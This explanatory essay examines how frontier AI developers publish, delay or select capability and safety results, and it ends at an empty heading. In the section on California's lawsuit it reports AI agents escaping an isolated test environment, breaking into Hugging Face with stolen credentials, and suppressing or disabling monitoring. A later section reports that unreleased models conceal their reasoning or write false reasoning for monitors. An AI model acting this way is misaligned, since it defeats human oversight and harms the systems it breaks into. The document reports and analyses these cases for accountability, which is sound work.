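# Selective disclosure of internal capability assessments by frontier AI developers

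## What do AI developers measure, and when is publishing it selective?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They test their models during and after training to guide the training, to advertise the product, and to learn whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A capability assessment is any internal test, study or judgement of what a model can do. Developers keep many of these assessments within the company and publish others, mostly in system cards (also called model cards), which report a model's tests and risks and usually come out when the model is released.

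Selective disclosure means publishing only part of what a developer knows, chosen or timed so that the audience gets a different picture than the full record would give. Other industries have a long history of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions data and that Merck obscured worrying data on its drug Vioxx for five years. AI test results are also harder to interpret, because the model keeps changing while the developer tests it and its score depends on how hard the tester tries.

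### From checkpoint to release

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a convenient model to follow because its system card is more than 200 pages long and covers most of the stages. Anthropic offers the same model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards.

During training, Anthropic saves copies of the model, called snapshots. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, staff test several snapshots, then judge the risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Unless otherwise noted, the published figures come from the final snapshot.

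Most of the numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Customers use them to compare products. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, scores on 212 benchmarks. The capabilities chapter of the public card covers just under forty, and other chapters add safety tests. The gap alone is not evidence of bad intent, because benchmarks overlap and old ones stop distinguishing between strong models.

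Dangerous-capability tests measure abilities that a criminal or a hostile state would want. In one, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of known crashes in Firefox 147, with some of the browser's defences missing, and the model built working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, succeeded in 221. For biology and chemistry, the company had specialists work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third rated its help 0.

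Those specialists mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because test scores don't distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that can't. The result can depend on which version is tested. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as a hacking task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so Fable 5.1 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Mythos 5.1, with the filters off, has the strongest hacking abilities of any model Anthropic had released up to then. A developer could truthfully publish either set of results. Anthropic published the Mythos results and explained why it left out the others.

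Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance in a test, through better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts or extra training on the task (fine-tuning). For example, ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 of 16 markers of progress when it worked uninterrupted, and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early, which is about the easiest form of elicitation. Developers generally aim in their safety policies for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). But McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards that got in the way.

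Some of the most important evidence comes from staff experience rather than tests. Anthropic's staff use a new model in their research and engineering before release, and for Mythos 5.1 the company called this experience the most significant factor in its judgement that the model cannot replace its researchers. Sometimes it also runs a formal survey. In April 2026, technical staff reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled overall research progress. METR suspects that the staff's fourfold figure was too high.

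Developers use all of this to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 meets neither condition. Its evidence on the second includes internal measures, many of which it removed from its public risk report as sensitive.

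These judgements are less definite than the word "threshold" suggests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the next model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model fell short of the higher biology threshold but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. Crossing a threshold does have consequences. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI placed the model at its Critical level for cybersecurity and described stronger protections for both internal development and the released product.

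Outsiders see only a small part of what developers measure. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran three tests of its own, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also used one source that it could not disclose. Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. METR (2026) drafted the summary of its findings on that model, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds for either model.

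An internal model is one that the developer runs or uses but has not released. Anthropic publishes system cards with releases, so an internal model may never get one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and data generation, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Outsiders know of Model 2 because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which is published on a separate schedule from the system cards, also covers unreleased models.

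### Four forms, two directions

An invented developer, Larkfield, can supply an example of each form of selective disclosure.

Withholding a result is the plainest form of selective disclosure. Larkfield runs a trial in which students with the model's help complete a difficult step in growing a virus, while students without it fail, and the system card never mentions the trial. If Larkfield instead publishes the trial four months after launch, when customers have already signed their contracts, it is delaying. Larkfield reframes a result if it reports that the model broke into 30 of 50 test networks but writes that the model "cannot reliably" attack networks. It chooses among results if it runs a coding test with eight different setups, gets scores between 61 and 74 per cent, and reports the 74 without mentioning the other seven.

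The same company can have reasons to publish a flattering coding score and to leave out a virus trial that points to danger, since customers pay for ability while evidence of danger brings demands from regulators and obligations under the company's own policy. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier criticism of companies for overstating ability and for understating danger. Some companies tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their own models with competitors' outdated scores. Some reports gave safety results only for models with safeguards already in place, which makes a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way around them. Elicitation can also skew results in either direction. If a developer works harder to draw out a model's abilities for the sales figure than for the hazard figure, the two figures together are misleading,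 even though each accurately records what happened in the test.

Developers can emphasise different things to different audiences without leaving anything out. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic told customers that the model had helped engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible and had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the same model did not cross the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz rejects that judgement, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. A model can excel at some tasks and still be unable to replace a research staff, so the contrast between the two documents proves nothing by itself, but it is a reason to ask for the underlying evidence.

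### What would prove it

Anyone who calls a disclosure selective has to show that the developer had the missing result when it published, and that the result would have changed the reader's understanding. Showing that the developer had the result usually takes an internal document, a named witness, court papers or an outside reviewer who has seen the records. An unnamed source's account in the press is an allegation until such evidence supports it. Dates also matter because developers revise system cards after release. OpenAI (2026) keeps a log of changes to its card for GPT-6 Astra. In late September 2026, after the launch, the company added results from updated alignment tests and a new appendix on a set of agents built on the model.

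A thin report does not by itself show that a developer published selectively. The card for Mythos 5.1 contains no results from a group of automated AI research tests that Anthropic had used on earlier models. Anthropic explains that it did not run them this time because recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them, so on its account there was no result to withhold. Avoiding a test for fear of the result is a different fault, and harder to prove. Omissions may also come from carelessness. McCaslin and colleagues find that many model reports omit basic details of method, and note that the people who run and review the tests often work under intense time pressure.

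METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) illustrates how access to the records changes what an outsider can establish. Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company based its judgement that the model could not automate research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Five participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

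METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it called the published summary inaccurate. It expected Anthropic to correct the wording. METR did not accuse the company of intending to mislead, and it agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. The discrepancy was modest, but METR could document it, and no reader of the public report could have found it.

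Developers sometimes have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Anthropic says it may redact text from its risk reports if the text would help someone misuse a model, or if it would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

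### The promise made in Seoul

Developers have promised openness in general terms. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

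The full text, archived by AGORA (2024), contains eight numbered commitments. The first commits companies to assessing risks before they deploy a model and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The second commits them to setting thresholds for intolerable risk and monitoring how close a model comes to reaching them.

Under commitment VII, companies promise to be open with the public about their "implementation" of the first six. They may hold information back where publishing it would raise risks or give away commercial secrets to an extent out of proportion to the benefit for society. It is unclear whether the proportionality test applies to both exceptions or only to commercial information. Companies should still share the details they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

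Because the wording refers to "implementation", a company could describe its testing process in public, keep most of the results to itself, and fairly argue that it had kept its word. The preamble comes closer to a promise about results, because signatories affirm that they will follow current best practice, which includes publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations. It does not require them to report every result, and each company decides when an exception applies. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) takes up one question the wording leaves open. The text also sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, a gap that mattered in the 2025 dispute over Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

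## Which results came out late, in part or not at all?

Late or missing safety reports are the easiest cases to document, because anyone can check when a model was released and whether its report had been published by then. In several cases from 2025, a developer released a model and published its safety report weeks later or never. It is harder to establish what a company's unpublished study contained, or what staff know about a model that the public has never used.

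### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" on 25 March 2025. It advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it published no model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compares the release with three promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish a report on every major public model more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to include dangerous-capability tests, as far as a company could responsibly publish them, and the results of adversarial testing. Google accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7 countries that October and the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

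Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". By its own account, then, Google already had results when it chose not to publish them, which is usually hard to prove. It denied only that the delay broke a promise.

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in mid-April, about three weeks after the model's release, and ran to six pages. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he said it lacked details of red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous material such as bioweapon instructions out of a model. He suggested that Google might have released the model before it finished testing and still not have finished, or that it might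 have finished but had a new policy of holding the results until all of its users had the model.

Google's statements fit the second explanation better. The company said a more detailed technical report would follow with the final version, and that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that versions fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity might then never get their own report, even though fine-tuning can markedly change a model's behaviour.

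Google published the longer report in late June, three months after the preview. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, but had passed an early-warning mark for hacking ability. A government or a security team would have wanted to know that sooner. But Google had updated the model since March, so the June result doesn't prove what the company knew then.

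Google was also slow to explain who else had tested the model. It had given earlier Gemini models to the UK government's AI Security Institute to evaluate. In April it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the institute or its American counterpart had received this one. In August a spokesperson told Time that the UK institute had received it only after the public release. The company told Fortune that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Anyone who read only the statement to Fortune would probably assume that the institute had checked the model before launch.

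Those statements answered an open letter of 29 August 2025, signed by 60 British parliamentarians and published by the campaign group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable for every release, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing, with the dates of their tests. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

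Google and the lawmakers disagree about whether a preview counts as a release. If it doesn't, Google's position is coherent, because the detailed report was always meant to accompany the final version. But people could use the preview through two Google services, and the company was offering the model widely to American college students. Any help the model could give a criminal was already available in the preview. The lawmakers have the better argument about the purpose of the promise, but their case is weaker on the wording of the Seoul text because it sets no deadline.

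### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI had already done something similar. On 2 February 2025 it launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the system card 23 days later, on 25 February, when it extended the tool to cheaper plans. Nolan and Kahn treat the delay as a failure to report on time. In the card, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests suggested its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

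OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This explanation is reasonable, since the White House pledge covered only models beyond the state of the art, and OpenAI published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini that same week. If a company has assessed its strongest model, its weaker models are less likely to have unexpected dangerous capabilities.

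Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety evaluation had found some risks, rated below the level that would block a release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had passed that level. A model can also trail on most benchmarks and still lead on one dangerous skill. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to a public web page of safety scores, but the page covered topics such as harmful content and attempts to get around safeguards, not weapons-related abilities.

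That April, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it assesses before release under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Persuasion here means a model's power to manipulate people or make them believe falsehoods. Experts disagreed about the revised policy as a whole, and some praised OpenAI for being open about its process. Still, readers of later system cards would have to remember the old policy to notice that persuasion was missing.

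The longest wait for a first report was for Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Safety researchers at competing companies, including Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, objected publicly. OpenAI had been late with its own card in February, but nobody disputed that Grok 4 lacked one. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, wrote that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on the model. xAI published results in a model card dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. Grok 4 had scored above the human experts used for comparison on several biology tests.

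| Model | Developer | Released | First safety report | Wait | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Card published as access widened |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025; longer report in late June | About 3 weeks; about 3 months for the longer report | Full report due with the final version |
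| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | None | – | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Adviser said that xAI had run the tests |

Critics faulted Meta's card for Llama 4, from the same spring, for being as short as Google's, not for coming out late. The closest case from 2026 is OpenAI's late additions to its card for GPT-6 Astra, which is milder because customers already had a card to read.

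In the three late cases, the developer promoted the product at launch and published the evidence of danger afterwards. Each report contained at least one finding that a cautious reader would have wanted on the first day. The delays could have an innocent cause, since a benchmark table takes an afternoon to prepare, whereas a chapter on biological weapons needs specialists, reviewers and a decision about what is safe to print. Three cases are also very few, and nothing on the public record shows that a company delayed a report because of its contents. But the developers chose the release dates and could have waited for the reports.

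### Research that stayed inside

Outsiders expect a system card to be published eventually, even if it is late, but they have no such expectation for research papers. They usually learn that a company has held back a paper only when someone inside complains.

The Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about tougher vetting, more layers of approval, and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Most of this concerns trade secrets. Google had published the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and did not want to give rivals its next invention.

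Some of the scientists' accounts are closer to selective disclosure. One former researcher said the company had become reluctant to release papers that showed Gemini performing worse than other models. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had stopped the publication of a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it was concerned the paper would seem hostile. If both accounts are right, the company withheld unflattering results about a competitor's model as well as its own.

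In response, Google DeepMind confirmed that it was updating its policies, but said that the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish and that it had always been committed to advancing research. It did not say whether the new rules had stopped any particular paper because of its result. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses, and said that it routinely publishes such work under a responsible disclosure policy, which gives the affected company time to fix a flaw first.

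In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had grown more hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as job losses, and preferred findings that cast its technology favourably. At least two members of its economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, described in a parting message to colleagues a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

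After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI is more than a research institution because it puts the technology into the world, so it should build solutions as well as describe problems. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had widened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team's work covers both disruption and benefits.

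Kwon's argument is a reasonable view of what a company owes society, but a poor rule for deciding what to publish. A study of job losses is useful to a government whether or not OpenAI has a remedy to offer, and the requirement to offer one applies only to bad news, since nobody asks for a solution to productivity gains. WIRED's account doesn't identify a specific finding that OpenAI suppressed. A change in which questions a team feels free to study is harder to see from outside than a rejected paper, and may matter more.

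Unlike these two disputes, an earlier OpenAI paper was mainly about testing what a model can do. It proposed a five-level scale of AI capability and also went unpublished, though people at the company disagree about why.

### California's count of incidents

In September 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI, and on 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly challenges OpenAI's safety practices, but it also contains the most concrete claim yet of a gap between a developer's internal and public records. Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint,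 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents.

These are incidents, not capability scores. A test score comes from a planned task with known conditions, while an incident reflects weak defences and poor supervision as much as the model's ability. But incidents can still reveal ability. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's account, reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the agents used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability. The incident was direct evidence that a model could break into a real company's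 systems, which is what hacking benchmarks are meant to predict.

Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later. He also lists other attacks that OpenAI and third parties have identified since. He says agents in these attacks targeted databases of widely used code and foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. An outside expert could use a complete list to work out which defences the models had beaten, how much human carelessness had helped them, and whether newer models succeed more often. A selected list can't support that analysis, because the reader doesn't know how the company selected it.

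OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July and published a report on it on 26 August. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites the October report and the later research against the company. He also objects that the public record is incomplete and that OpenAI would not complete it even for him. His office served a subpoena on 30 September. He alleges that the company answered with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

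OpenAI disputes that it hides things. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A fuller version of the statement, in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), lists a technical report, an independent report that OpenAI commissioned and published, notices to the affected organisations, and a new framework for finding and disclosing such behaviour. OpenAI also said that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so. In the quoted text, OpenAI neither disputes the figure of 80 nor explains why it differs from 27. Little follows from that, because a defendant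 has good reason not to argue its case in the press.

All of this is allegation. Bonta pleads his facts "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they have not yet proved a claim. The figure of 80 is better supported than most of the complaint, because he says OpenAI gave it to his own office, and he should be able to produce the letter or transcript. The comparison with 27 is harder to interpret, because "lost control" is Bonta's description and could cover an agent that opened a forbidden web page as well as one that broke into a hospital database. OpenAI may have discovered some incidents only recently. Others may involve unrepaired flaws in other people's systems, which security researchers normally keep quiet until the owners fix them. These explanations could account for a good part of the gap in the public record, but they are less persuasive as reasons to keep details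 from a regulator, who can receive them in confidence.

### What staff know about unreleased models

Bonta also alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are drastically more advanced than those on the market. Eight days after he filed, Axios reported a similar claim about both OpenAI and Anthropic in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely.

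One reason the sources gave was that rapid progress in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research had made the models difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something it should not do. The most advanced internal models reportedly sometimes conceal that reasoning or write a false version for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones, while others believed the problems could be fixed.

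Parts of this account have independent support. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. The models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased, and Anthropic itself had written about its "Model 2" in a risk report. This evidence leaves no serious doubt that both companies have had models stronger in at least some respects than the ones they sell. The claims about how much stronger they are, and about containment failures across the newest models, rest mainly on anonymous sources.

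Two dozen is a large number of sources for a story of this kind. It makes outright invention unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that their view is typical. Alarmed people have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones, and colleagues who talk to each other may be passing on the same few test results. Some of those who described the debates worked outside the two companies. "Many employees" could mean a majority of the safety staff or a vocal minority.

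An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model for security reasons. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that the stronger models exist or described what happened when staff tested them.

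The companies have voiced their worry publicly. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads work on making models act as their developers intend, wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. But general warnings are a poor substitute for the results behind them. A legislator who reads that progress is too fast can't tell whether the writer has seen a model escape from a test environment once or forty times. A company can also announce an internal model's mathematical proof immediately while delaying a system card indefinitely.

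### How good is the evidence?

The strongest evidence comes from the companies themselves. Google has acknowledged that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, when it had published no safety report, and that the UK institute got the model only after release. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 would have no technical safety report. Neither company accepts that it broke a promise, so the dispute is over their obligations rather than the facts.

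The release dates of Deep Research and Grok 4 and the dates on their cards are enough to show the delay. Hendrycks also said that xAI had results to publish. Neither the dates nor his statement explains why either company was late.

California's claim about the 80 incidents is stronger evidence than a leak but weaker than a document. A named official has made it in court and will have to support it, but it concerns something he says the defendant told his office. In the dispute over OpenAI's economic research, a named witness, Cunningham, and a memo from an executive together make it credible that colleagues disagreed about the team's purpose. The further claim that OpenAI became reluctant to publish bad news comes from unnamed people.

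The accounts of blocked papers at DeepMind and of uncontainable models at OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on unnamed sources. If true, these accounts would matter most, because they concern what the missing results were, while the well-documented cases mostly concern when a report appeared. A rejected manuscript with the reviewers' comments, or a dated report of a failed containment test, would do more to settle whether they are true than more anonymous interviews would.

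## How can published results mislead when every number is true?

A developer can publish its report on launch day, get every figure right and still leave readers with a false picture. A published test score depends on which version of the model the developer tested, how many attempts it allowed, how it counted refusals and which result it reported. Developers have to make these choices and make most of them for honest reasons, but the choices mislead readers who can't see them.

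### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard of AI models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and a statistical formula turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests. They found that a few companies had entered many unreleased variants under code names, and that the leaderboard did not publish the scores of variants that stayed private. By their count, Google entered ten variants between January and March 2025, and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, entered 27. Meta's total rises to 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for images is included.

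Suppose all 27 variants were equally good. Their scores would still differ, because each is based on a limited number of votes, which adds random error. Let s be the standard deviation of that error, roughly the typical distance between a score and the true rating. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 2s too high. The average excess is 0.6s for two variants, 1.5s for ten and 2.2s for 50, so most of the increase comes from the first few. A company that publishes only the top score is reporting a real measurement, but readers will take it for the result of a single test.

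Singh and colleagues tried this on the live leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If that is the usual 95 per cent range, s is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would score about 22 points too high.

Arena replied that the copies' margins of error overlap, so the two scores do not really differ. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism that publishing a lucky score as if it were typical inflates the result. Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The first figure implies a spread of about 65 points between variants and the second about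 27, and Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Its own estimate was an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Arena denied favouring anyone, saying that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test privately, as far as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no academic lab that had tested privately. Many of these researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome. The programmer Simon Willison, who has no models there, thought that Arena's first reply had not addressed the main point, which was that companies could enter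 dozens of models and quietly drop all but the winner.

Meta's 27 variants surely differed in quality, so choosing among them is partly a way of finding the best model, which Arena says is the purpose of the testing. The luck in the winning score fades only because people keep voting, whereas a fixed benchmark produces no new evidence unless someone pays to run it again. A developer that wanted a reassuring hazard score could also keep the lowest result, which would be about 2s too low. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this kind of selection could spread from general benchmarks to safety tests, though they give no example.

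### One attempt or ten

If a model solves a task in 10 per cent of single attempts, it will solve it at least once in about 65 per cent of sets of ten independent attempts, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent.

Larkfield, the invented developer, could mislead readers with two correct figures by printing its ten-attempt score of 65 in an advertisement and its single-attempt score of 10 in the hacking chapter of its system card. A customer who wants a contract summarised usually can't tell which of ten summaries is right, so the single-attempt score is the useful one. An attacker can try ten times to break into a server and will know when one attempt works, so the ten-attempt score is the better guide to the hacking risk.

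The calculation holds for a single task, but a benchmark score of 10 per cent is an average over many. If the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts won't raise the score. So 65 per cent is the upper limit for a benchmark score after ten attempts, and a reader who has one figure can't work out the other. Developers can solve this by publishing both figures with labels. OpenAI did so for o4-mini on a 2025 mathematics exam, reporting 99.5 per cent for single attempts and 100 per cent for several answers combined.

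Besides the number of attempts, an AI agent's score depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs its commands. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the scaffold can change GPT-5's result on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 per cent, and the result of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15 per cent. Dropping tasks can also change a score. OpenAI ran its o3 model on only 477 of that test's 500 problems because of technical difficulties. If a model scored 70 per cent on 477 problems and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be about 67 per cent. There is no sign that the problems OpenAI omitted were harder than the rest, but readers cannot check.

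### The two scores of o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which most rival models scored around 2 per cent. On 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI published its safety report on the finished model, Epoch AI reported a score of about 10 per cent from its own test. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, pointed out that both the model and the test might have changed in between.

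Epoch built the benchmark but took no part in OpenAI's test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's o3 score and Epoch's: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power per question, or an earlier set of 180 problems, where Epoch used 290. The difference in problem sets probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45, and if all 45 solved problems were still in the larger set, o3 would score about 16 per cent on it even if it failed every new problem.

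OpenAI explained to ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles, that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, with less computing power per question and extra tuning for chat and other products. The released model also scored lower on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview solved 76 per cent at its low setting and 88 per cent with the limits lifted, while the released model solved 41 per cent at low effort and 53 per cent at medium. At high effort, the released model returned too few answers for a fair score.

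The two accounts are consistent, and neither implies that the December figure was false. But the model that achieved it never went on sale, so a customer who remembered 25 per cent in April would have expected too much. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which solved over 32 per cent of the problems when OpenAI tested it with a programming tool and 11 per cent when Epoch tested it.

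OpenAI had also helped to fund FrontierMath, but its involvement became public only when it announced the record in December, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open about this. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so neither score is comparable with a current one.

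Gaps this large are not typical. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with its own runs for eight models from eight developers, and found only differences that chance could explain. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models that followed Meta's 27 variants, had a published score of 69.8 per cent and scored 67 in Epoch's test. But GPQA Diamond leaves developers few decisions about how to run the test, because the questions are multiple-choice and the model needs no scaffold. Epoch's scores are also uncertain by 2 to 3 points, so it could have missed a small but consistent exaggeration.

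### Which model took the test?

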